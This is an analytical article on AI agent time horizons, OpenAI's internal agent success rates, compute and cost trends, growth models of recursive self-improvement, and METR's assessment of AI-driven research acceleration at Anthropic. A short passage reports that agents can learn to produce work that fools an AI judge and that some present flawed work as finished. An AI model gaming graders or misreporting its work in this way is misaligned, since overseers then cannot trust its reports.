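| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |

The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the difference is too small to settle which is right. The 99% horizons from the two curves differ by a factor of about 17, so any statement about what agents can do 99% of the time depends more on the choice of curve than on the measurements.

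### Why a one-hour horizon leaves one-hour work undone

In METR's first published results, the best AI agent had a time horizon of about an hour. Epoch AI asked at the time why people still wrote their own emails, since most emails take less than an hour to write.

Part of its answer was that the horizon applied only to software. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds and scored about 73%. The best AI system scored a little over 40%, so its 50% horizon on those tasks was probably under two minutes. By contrast, Tamay Besiroglu estimated that a horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days by the early 1990s, though his conversion from chess ratings to time was speculative. A low horizon in one field may not last, however. Epoch AI itself expected systems to nearly saturate OSWorld by the end of 2025.

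Epoch AI also thought that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more. On METR's curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortened a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. Epoch AI conceded that nobody knows what rate is right in general, which weakens this part of the argument. For example, a first draft that someone will rewrite doesn't need to be right 99% of the time.

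Epoch AI's last reason was that jobs are bundles of tasks that are hard to separate. Its writer went through several emails he had received. Replying to one about a possible job required knowing whether he was interested and when he was free. Another followed up a conversation that no AI system had heard, and a third asked for feedback on work in a specialist field. A model could have written fluent replies, but it lacked the facts or preferences they had to express. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation in an office would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to get used to it.

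This also limits how far a company can get by cutting a long project into short tasks. Epoch AI calls it absurd to think that an agent that could do every one-second task could do any job one second at a time, because the pieces would depend on each other and it would be hard to tell which one had caused a failure. Cotra's argument that agents might handle very long projects by dividing them up is much more plausible because it relies on pieces that take weeks, but passing context between them would still take effort.

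More realistic test tasks may not help much. For the GDPval benchmark, OpenAI had hundreds of experts construct tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes GDPval and still calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will do people's jobs. The alternative is to record how often agents succeed at work that somebody needed done.

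### Agents on real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of this kind, covering the tasks that its own research staff give to coding agents. OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. An AI classifier examined the agents' work and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks into bands by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain and did not plot any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI revised the method for its update of 18 November, which gave these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

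| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied at least as much by kind of work. TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Success rates for narrower categories include the 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models.

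OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Because success rates differ widely between kinds of work, such a change could raise the overall rate without any improvement in the agents. Suppose a time band contained only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and model-serving code, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, the band's success rate would rise from 30% to 52%. The bias could also go the other way, because researchers may trust better agents with harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

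Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could matter just as much. If 40 of every 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Outcomes are probably harder to judge in open-ended work, where agents do worst, so the published rates may well be too high.

The classifier can also cause errors, because an agent can learn to produce work that looks good to an AI judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing such work and often loses track of what its user wanted. He reports mostly negative feedback from users, despite the model's great skill at hard problems. OpenAI released the model on the day of the November report, so its faults may not have affected the October figures. But a company that uses AI to judge its agents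 should compare a sample of the AI's verdicts with the verdicts of the people who asked for the work.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's staff find mistakes in work that agents present as finished, and that correcting them can take a lot of effort. In the September data, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The agents are evidently still useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a small survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. An assistant that fails half its longer assignments can still be worth having if it is fast, can work on several things at once and has a supervisor who can recognize a good result.

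### Naam's case against the projections

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these data to challenge the projections. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. This is higher than the figure in OpenAI's own data because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and Naam estimates a task length of about nine minutes from it at the same success rate. Google's chart covers only one period, so it gives no growth rate.

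Naam projected the models' 80% horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The projections were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, which implies projected horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively. The original AI 2027 scenario's projection was more than 100 times too high.

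A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 25 index points by the same rule. Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap equals nearly two years of progress. An error in the conversion can't easily explain all of it, because Naam's four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's tests and needs no conversion, and it is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

Much of the gap may come from whose time each side counts. An expert on the code might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, the same task could count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. Naam acknowledges this but points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. Removing the full factor of ten would leave gaps of only 3.3 and 4.1 times, or about two doublings.

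However, familiarity with the code cannot explain a growing gap unless the tasks change too. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. This is the more important half of his argument, because slower growth, unlike a fixed lag, pushes the projected dates back further every year.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the writer Richard Hanania responds to a critic who had told him that exponential growth on METR's tasks and other measures pointed to very short timelines. Hanania cites Naam's chart as a sign that such graphs can mislead, but he provides no independent check of its numbers.

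### One set of data, two growth rates

OpenAI's two published bands are enough for a rough check of whether growth has been slow. The geometric midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is 170 minutes, and that of the four-to-eight-hour band is 339 minutes, exactly one doubling longer. Passing METR's logistic curve through both success rates in each month gives the following horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
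|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real research tasks that agents can complete 50% of the time grew almost as fast as it did on METR's tests, but the length they can complete 80% of the time hardly grew. The odds of success rose faster on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On this fit, agents became much more likely to complete work that takes hours but only slightly more reliable on work that takes minutes.

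These estimates are rough, and the 80% row is especially weak because it uses only two points to extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If October's success rate in the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and at 38% it would have been under seven minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 121 and 141 minutes in both cases. The success rates for shorter tasks in OpenAI's full chart are a much better basis for an 80% horizon and should replace the figures in that row.

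How much the gap grew therefore depends heavily on the success bar. A trend that doubles every 3.6 months, the pace reported for METR's tests in November, grows almost fourfold in seven months. OpenAI's real tasks fell behind this trend by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% bar and about 3 at the 80% bar. Naam's claim holds in both cases, but at the 50% bar the difference is small enough that a change in the tasks people delegated could explain it.

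The gap in level also looks different at 50%. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is 18 times 133 minutes. That is the top of the 5-to-18-fold range that METR found between outsiders and its own maintainers, so familiarity with the code could in principle account for the whole difference, but only if OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the work. In September, OpenAI described them only as the time a human would take. It could settle this by timing its own researchers and some equally skilled outsiders on a sample of the same tasks.

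## What drives the trend: spending, compute and AI's own research

How far the trend can be extrapolated depends on how long its causes last. Agents improved while AI companies bought more chips, hired more researchers and found cheaper ways to train models, and none of these inputs can grow at the past rate indefinitely. More recently, the companies have also used agents for AI research. If the agents help only a little, progress will slow when spending does, but if they help enough, it could speed up even with no further growth in chips or staff.

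### How fast the inputs have grown

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides the growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, into three factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so a company needs only a third of the compute to repeat last year's result. Multiplying the three gives about 11-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold.

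Nine economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham collected estimates of more inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The next table combines their list with the DeepMind figures.

| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold, over six decades | Genewein and colleagues |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5-fold, over the last decade | Genewein and colleagues |
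| Compute used to train a model | 4- to 5-fold since 2010 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Capacity of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to 10-fold, depending on the method | Cunningham and colleagues |

The figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency matter most and are among the least certain. There is little public data on the compute used to train models released since 2024. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as the part of the improvement that extra compute can't explain, so any error in the compute figures carries over to the efficiency estimate.

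Spending will probably run into a limit first. At 2.5-fold a year, it grows 39-fold in four years, so an industry that spent 0.5% of the world's output would then be spending nearly 20% of it. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. Funding could also stop much earlier, because AI companies pay for most of their expansion with outside investment rather than revenue, and investors can change their minds. Hiring faces a similar limit, since a company with 2,000 employees that tripled its workforce every year would have almost half a million after five years.

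Developers also have to turn money into working data centres, which need chips, memory and electricity at the same time, so the scarcest of these limits how fast they can be built. Local opposition also led US developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

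### If compute grows more slowly

If spending on hardware stayed at its present level, chips would still improve 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, and the horizon would double about every six and a half months instead of every four. But if progress in algorithms depends on compute, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, that progress would slow too, and the horizon would double only about every 13 months.

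The longer estimate follows from a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that an agent's horizon depends on effective compute and that the only input to better algorithms is compute for experiments. Both horizons and research compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given these assumptions, the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of compute:

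future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon's doubling time becomes twice as long.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute improved the fit to 95%, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

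They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this projection, agents with a 50% horizon of one month arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those with an 80% horizon of one month arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings needed to get there happen after compute growth slows.

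Progress since then has probably removed much of the first delay. At recent rates, agents would reach a one-month horizon during 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. Reaching a horizon of a working year would take another 3.6 doublings after that, so a slowdown could still delay it considerably.

The recent pace also makes it doubtful that horizons simply follow compute. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's research compute and its horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. METR's November update reportedly has horizons growing about tenfold a year, while the total capacity of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. Either the leading companies are getting a rising share of the chips, or something else, such as better reinforcement learning or help from AI, accounts for part of the gain.

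### What longer tasks cost

Besides training a larger model, a company can improve an agent's results by letting it reason for longer on each task. This takes more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, argues that much of the recent progress came from using more inference compute and that continuing this will be expensive. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If the cost of a run rises faster than the length of the task, agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons grow. For example, if each doubling of the horizon tripled the cost of a run, five doublings would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive relative to a person.

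Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but thinks he overstates how long the burden will last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of reaching a fixed test score. One found that it had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, and the other found 13-fold a year. At the lowest of those rates, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years. Epoch AI also says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that companies have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

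Existing AI abilities are getting cheaper, but each new advance at the frontier could still cost more than the last. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, used METR's data to compare the average inference cost of a successful run with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks at each model's 50% horizon, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one leading model to the next. The ratio was also no higher for longer tasks. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, or $25 for an eight-hour task at $100 an hour, horizons doubled about every three months.

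Redwood Research's post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that we should expect an agent to cost more on a larger task, just as a person does. Ord's concern applies only if the agent's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost.

Redwood Research's measure leaves out failed runs and the time people spend checking results. Including failed runs could roughly double the cost at a 50% success rate, but a cap as low as 1/32 leaves room for both. So cost does not seem to have held agents back on METR's tasks. But these tasks need little computing apart from the agent itself, whereas AI research often needs expensive experiments.

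### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget, including the cost of experiments, above which money is better spent on a person than on an agent. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at between $0 and $3,300 for six models working on the NanoGPT contest's training program.

METR assumes that people keep gaining 1% for every $2,500 spent, while an agent's gains typically come quickly and then level off. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six agents, fell behind people at $3,300, when a person would have gained 1.3%. With $10,000, a person would have gained 4%, while Opus 4.8 ended with about 1.5%.

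An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily beat a person on a budget of $10,000 if a company runs it ten times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks them faster than a person, but running it again adds nothing because those branches are already bare, while a person picks more slowly but can reach higher ones.

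The agents' attempts fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but he called most of them "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. He would have rejected some of the larger gains as too closely fitted to the contest's target. Without those gains, about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's remained.

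The dollar figures depend heavily on how much METR thinks human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, so the size of the agents' improvement, 1 to 1.5%, is a better guide than the horizon. That improvement is small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest over two years.

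The test may have understated what agents can do. METR thinks its setup encouraged agents to run too many experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting program, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. The test also did not cover people working with agents, which is how companies normally use them. The Decoder notes that METR did not test the newest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. But the companies may have trained their models on the contest, which would make the results too favourable.

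An expenditure horizon exists only while returns diminish faster for agents than for people. If an agent outperformed people at every budget, it would have no such horizon, and by many definitions AI would have automated this kind of research.

### When better AI produces better AI

The idea that AI could drive its own progress is much older than today's agents. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the term "intelligence explosion" to a 1965 article by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Today's economists consider that conclusion premature because improvements may get harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them.

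Their models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technological progress. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by its efficiency, and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = constant × R^L × A^(−B)

L is the return to effort. If L is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. B is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If B is 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% less growth each time A doubles.

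Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(L−B). As A grows, this rate rises if L exceeds B, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if L is less than B.

With L at 0.6 and B at 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. An unlimited number of doublings would therefore take a total of 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, so A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. The next table gives the total time in multiples of the first doubling time.

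| Doublings of A | L = 0.6, B = 0.5 | L = B | L = 0.5, B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| Without limit | 14.9 | never ends | never ends |

Self-sustaining acceleration can be gradual. If efficiency triples in the first year, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months. With L at 0.6 and B at 0.5, five doublings take 33 months, compared with 38 months under ordinary exponential growth. Even after almost three years, an observer would have trouble telling the two apart. With L at 1 and B at 0.5, each doubling would take only 71% as long as the last, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 26 months.

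No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect some limit to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before that point, though nobody knows at what level. The number of doublings before the limit matters more to a forecaster than whether the formula reaches infinity.

Past data can give the ratio L/B, but not L and B separately, because the scale of A is arbitrary. If efficiency and research effort had both grown at steady rates, the ratio would equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the ratio, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The chess and vision estimates happen to match the slowing and accelerating cases in the table, but their uncertainty ranges, 0.53 to 1.12 for chess and 0.4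 to 3.6 for vision, both include 1.

In the NanoGPT contest, each 1% gain took people about the same amount of work while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so B was close to zero over that range. But earlier gains had cost only about $200 per 1%, because people were adopting known techniques. METR doubts that the work needed per 1% gain would stay constant over a wider range, and its estimates of that work are very rough.

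### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

The simple formula assumes that AI does all the research. People still do much of it, so a better model raises research effort by much less than the formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues asked how large the effect would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or human staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and avoid the term recursive self-improvement, which some people use for any feedback and others only for full automation.

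Their answer uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been growing threefold a year, which implies a return of one, so 15% more effort eventually produces 15% more efficiency. From the relation between compute and index scores, they estimate that 15% more efficiency adds about one point. If a model one point better on the index raises research effort by 15%, each one-point gain therefore eventually leads to another of about the same size. If it raises effort by less than 15%, each gain is smaller than the one before and the process dies out.

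For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measurable effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

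A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9%, each point that comes from outside the loop, for example from new chips, produces slightly more than half a point in the next round, then about a third of a point, and so on. Including the original point, the total is about 2.3 points. Progress would be more than twice as fast as without the feedback, but it would still depend on those outside inputs.

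The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on several estimates. If algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the engineers' figure. But research effort may be growing more than threefold a year now that companies run so many agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

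The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. Suppose the first ten points made engineers only 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to increase and do not rule out it soon passing the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

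The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train even better models. Acceleration is easier to sustain with this loop included, but the loop works more slowly because companies have to build data centres. It also depends on whether customers benefit from the abilities that improve. AI could become much better at tasks that are easy to verify, such as optimising code, without improving much at the messier work that most firms would pay for.

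### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

Speeding up part of a job has limited value if the rest takes as long as before. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Speeding up 80% of AI research tenfold gives 1/(0.2 + 0.08), which is about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the remaining 20% would limit the gain to five times.

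A similar limit applies to the parts of an AI system. If AI greatly improves one component but cannot improve another, the second soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Some components can also improve only so far. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI research may go through growth spurts, which end when AI can no longer improve the easy component and could resume if it learns to improve the next.

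Amdahl's law is a strong reason to doubt that automating most of research would be enough to cause an explosion, but a weaker one if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. The maximum speedup is 20-fold when 95% of the work is automated and 100-fold when 99% is. The law also assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed, but a laboratory with abundant programming capacity and scarce human attention could change its methods to use more programming.

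Tadepalli built these considerations into a growth model. He objects that the standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model instead divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks).

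An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimated capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's suite. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did half of the work today, they would do 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. Over those three doublings, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 2 times to about 31 times.

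In his model, an explosion requires the return on each kind of progress to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency estimate is barely high enough, and both are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right.

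Knowing how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, whereas knowing the horizon's growth rate exactly would remove almost none. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

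The capability estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that an agent can do every research task shorter than its horizon, but length explains only about half of the variation in results on METR's longer tasks, and agents are weakest at judgment. If a tenth of research depended on judgments that agents could not make even with very long horizons, people would remain a bottleneck and the model's condition would fail. Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than the best people at choosing research directions, which would raise the estimate.

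His study and the one that found the loop too weak mostly answer different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Both put the return to research close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues asked how much AI adds to research today, while people still do much of it, whereas Tadepalli asked what would happen as the human share approached zero. The feedback could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

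### Whether experiments need ever more compute

Tadepalli's model omits the need for compute to run experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other development work rather than final training runs. A million AI researchers would achieve little if each had to wait months for enough chips to test an idea.

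Suppose that, in the simple growth equation, AI labour and experiments each account for half of research effort, meaning that doubling AI labour alone raises total effort by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. With chips fixed, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(0.5L − B). With L at 0.6 and B at 0.5, the exponent falls from 0.1 to −0.2 and growth slows. AI labour's share would have to be at least 83% for growth not to slow.

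That share can change as AI labour becomes abundant. If researchers can easily make up for missing experiments by thinking harder or designing better ones, labour's share stays high. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour soon becomes worthless. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which case is closer to the truth, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their economic model. One implied that labour can hardly substitute for compute, and the other implied that it easily can. The data cover only four companies, all of which increased staff and compute together, so they give little evidence of what happens when only one of the two inputs increases.

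The main reason to expect a bottleneck is that many improvements help only in large models. In one study that Tadepalli uses, specific innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, so the gain without larger models would have been only 2.6-fold. If this is right, better algorithms would help much less if compute stopped growing. Researchers would also have to test many of their ideas at close to full size. METR notes that the value of a new pretraining method for a leading model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on compute.

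Other parts of the work are cheap to test, including ways of running a finished model faster and many changes to its later training. The two NanoGPT contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. Their training runs take under two minutes, however, so their experience may not apply to models that train for months.

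AI agents are also beginning to use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that moves chips from experiments to agents presumably expects the agents to contribute more, which suggests that experiments are not yet the only constraint on research. It would be informative to know how far this shift continues, but AI companies don't publish how they divide their compute.

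Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the companies run trials that give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If most said that doubling the researchers would hardly help, AI labour alone would be unlikely to produce an explosion.

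## Whether AI has begun to speed up AI research

Outsiders can rarely measure how much AI contributes to AI research, because companies keep most of the relevant data private. But Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI.

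The data included test scores of unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys and spending on agents. According to the summary thezvi quotes, METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

Before seeing the evidence, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so speeding up progress overall should take a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project thought the pace had about doubled. They still disagreed, and would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

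METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae. If Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as before, that estimate implies it would progress at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

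METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This matters for the feedback models, in which a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent AI labour from speeding up research. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

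### The break in the trend

The main public evidence is a graph of scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On such an index, a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

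dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives roughly 15 points a year for the earlier period.

The graph includes three recent models that Anthropic had not released. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times without the newest of these models in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with it. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9. The difference is small compared with the interval, but the extra models extend the steep part of the graph, which makes a single step up in early 2026 a less convincing explanation.

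Some of the unreleased models provide less new information than others. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. They may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones. The slope would look too steep if the graph dated public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training, because the newest points would then sit too far to the left.

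METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval because it accounts for doubts about the index itself. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, so progress on other work may have accelerated less. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. METR also lists reasons the acceleration could be larger than estimated. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

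Time horizons offer a rough outside check. By Naam's rule of thumb, the horizon doubles with every five index points, so it would double every four months at 15 points a year and about every two months at 29. Press accounts of METR's November update give a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, so horizons don't appear to have sped up to the pace the AECI implies. METR's finding about Anthropic could still be right, because the update covers other companies and leaves out unreleased models, and the rule may not apply to the AECI. But the update suggests that public models in general do not yet show the acceleration.

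### What staff reports can show

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reported that this was double their estimate from a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one employee's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

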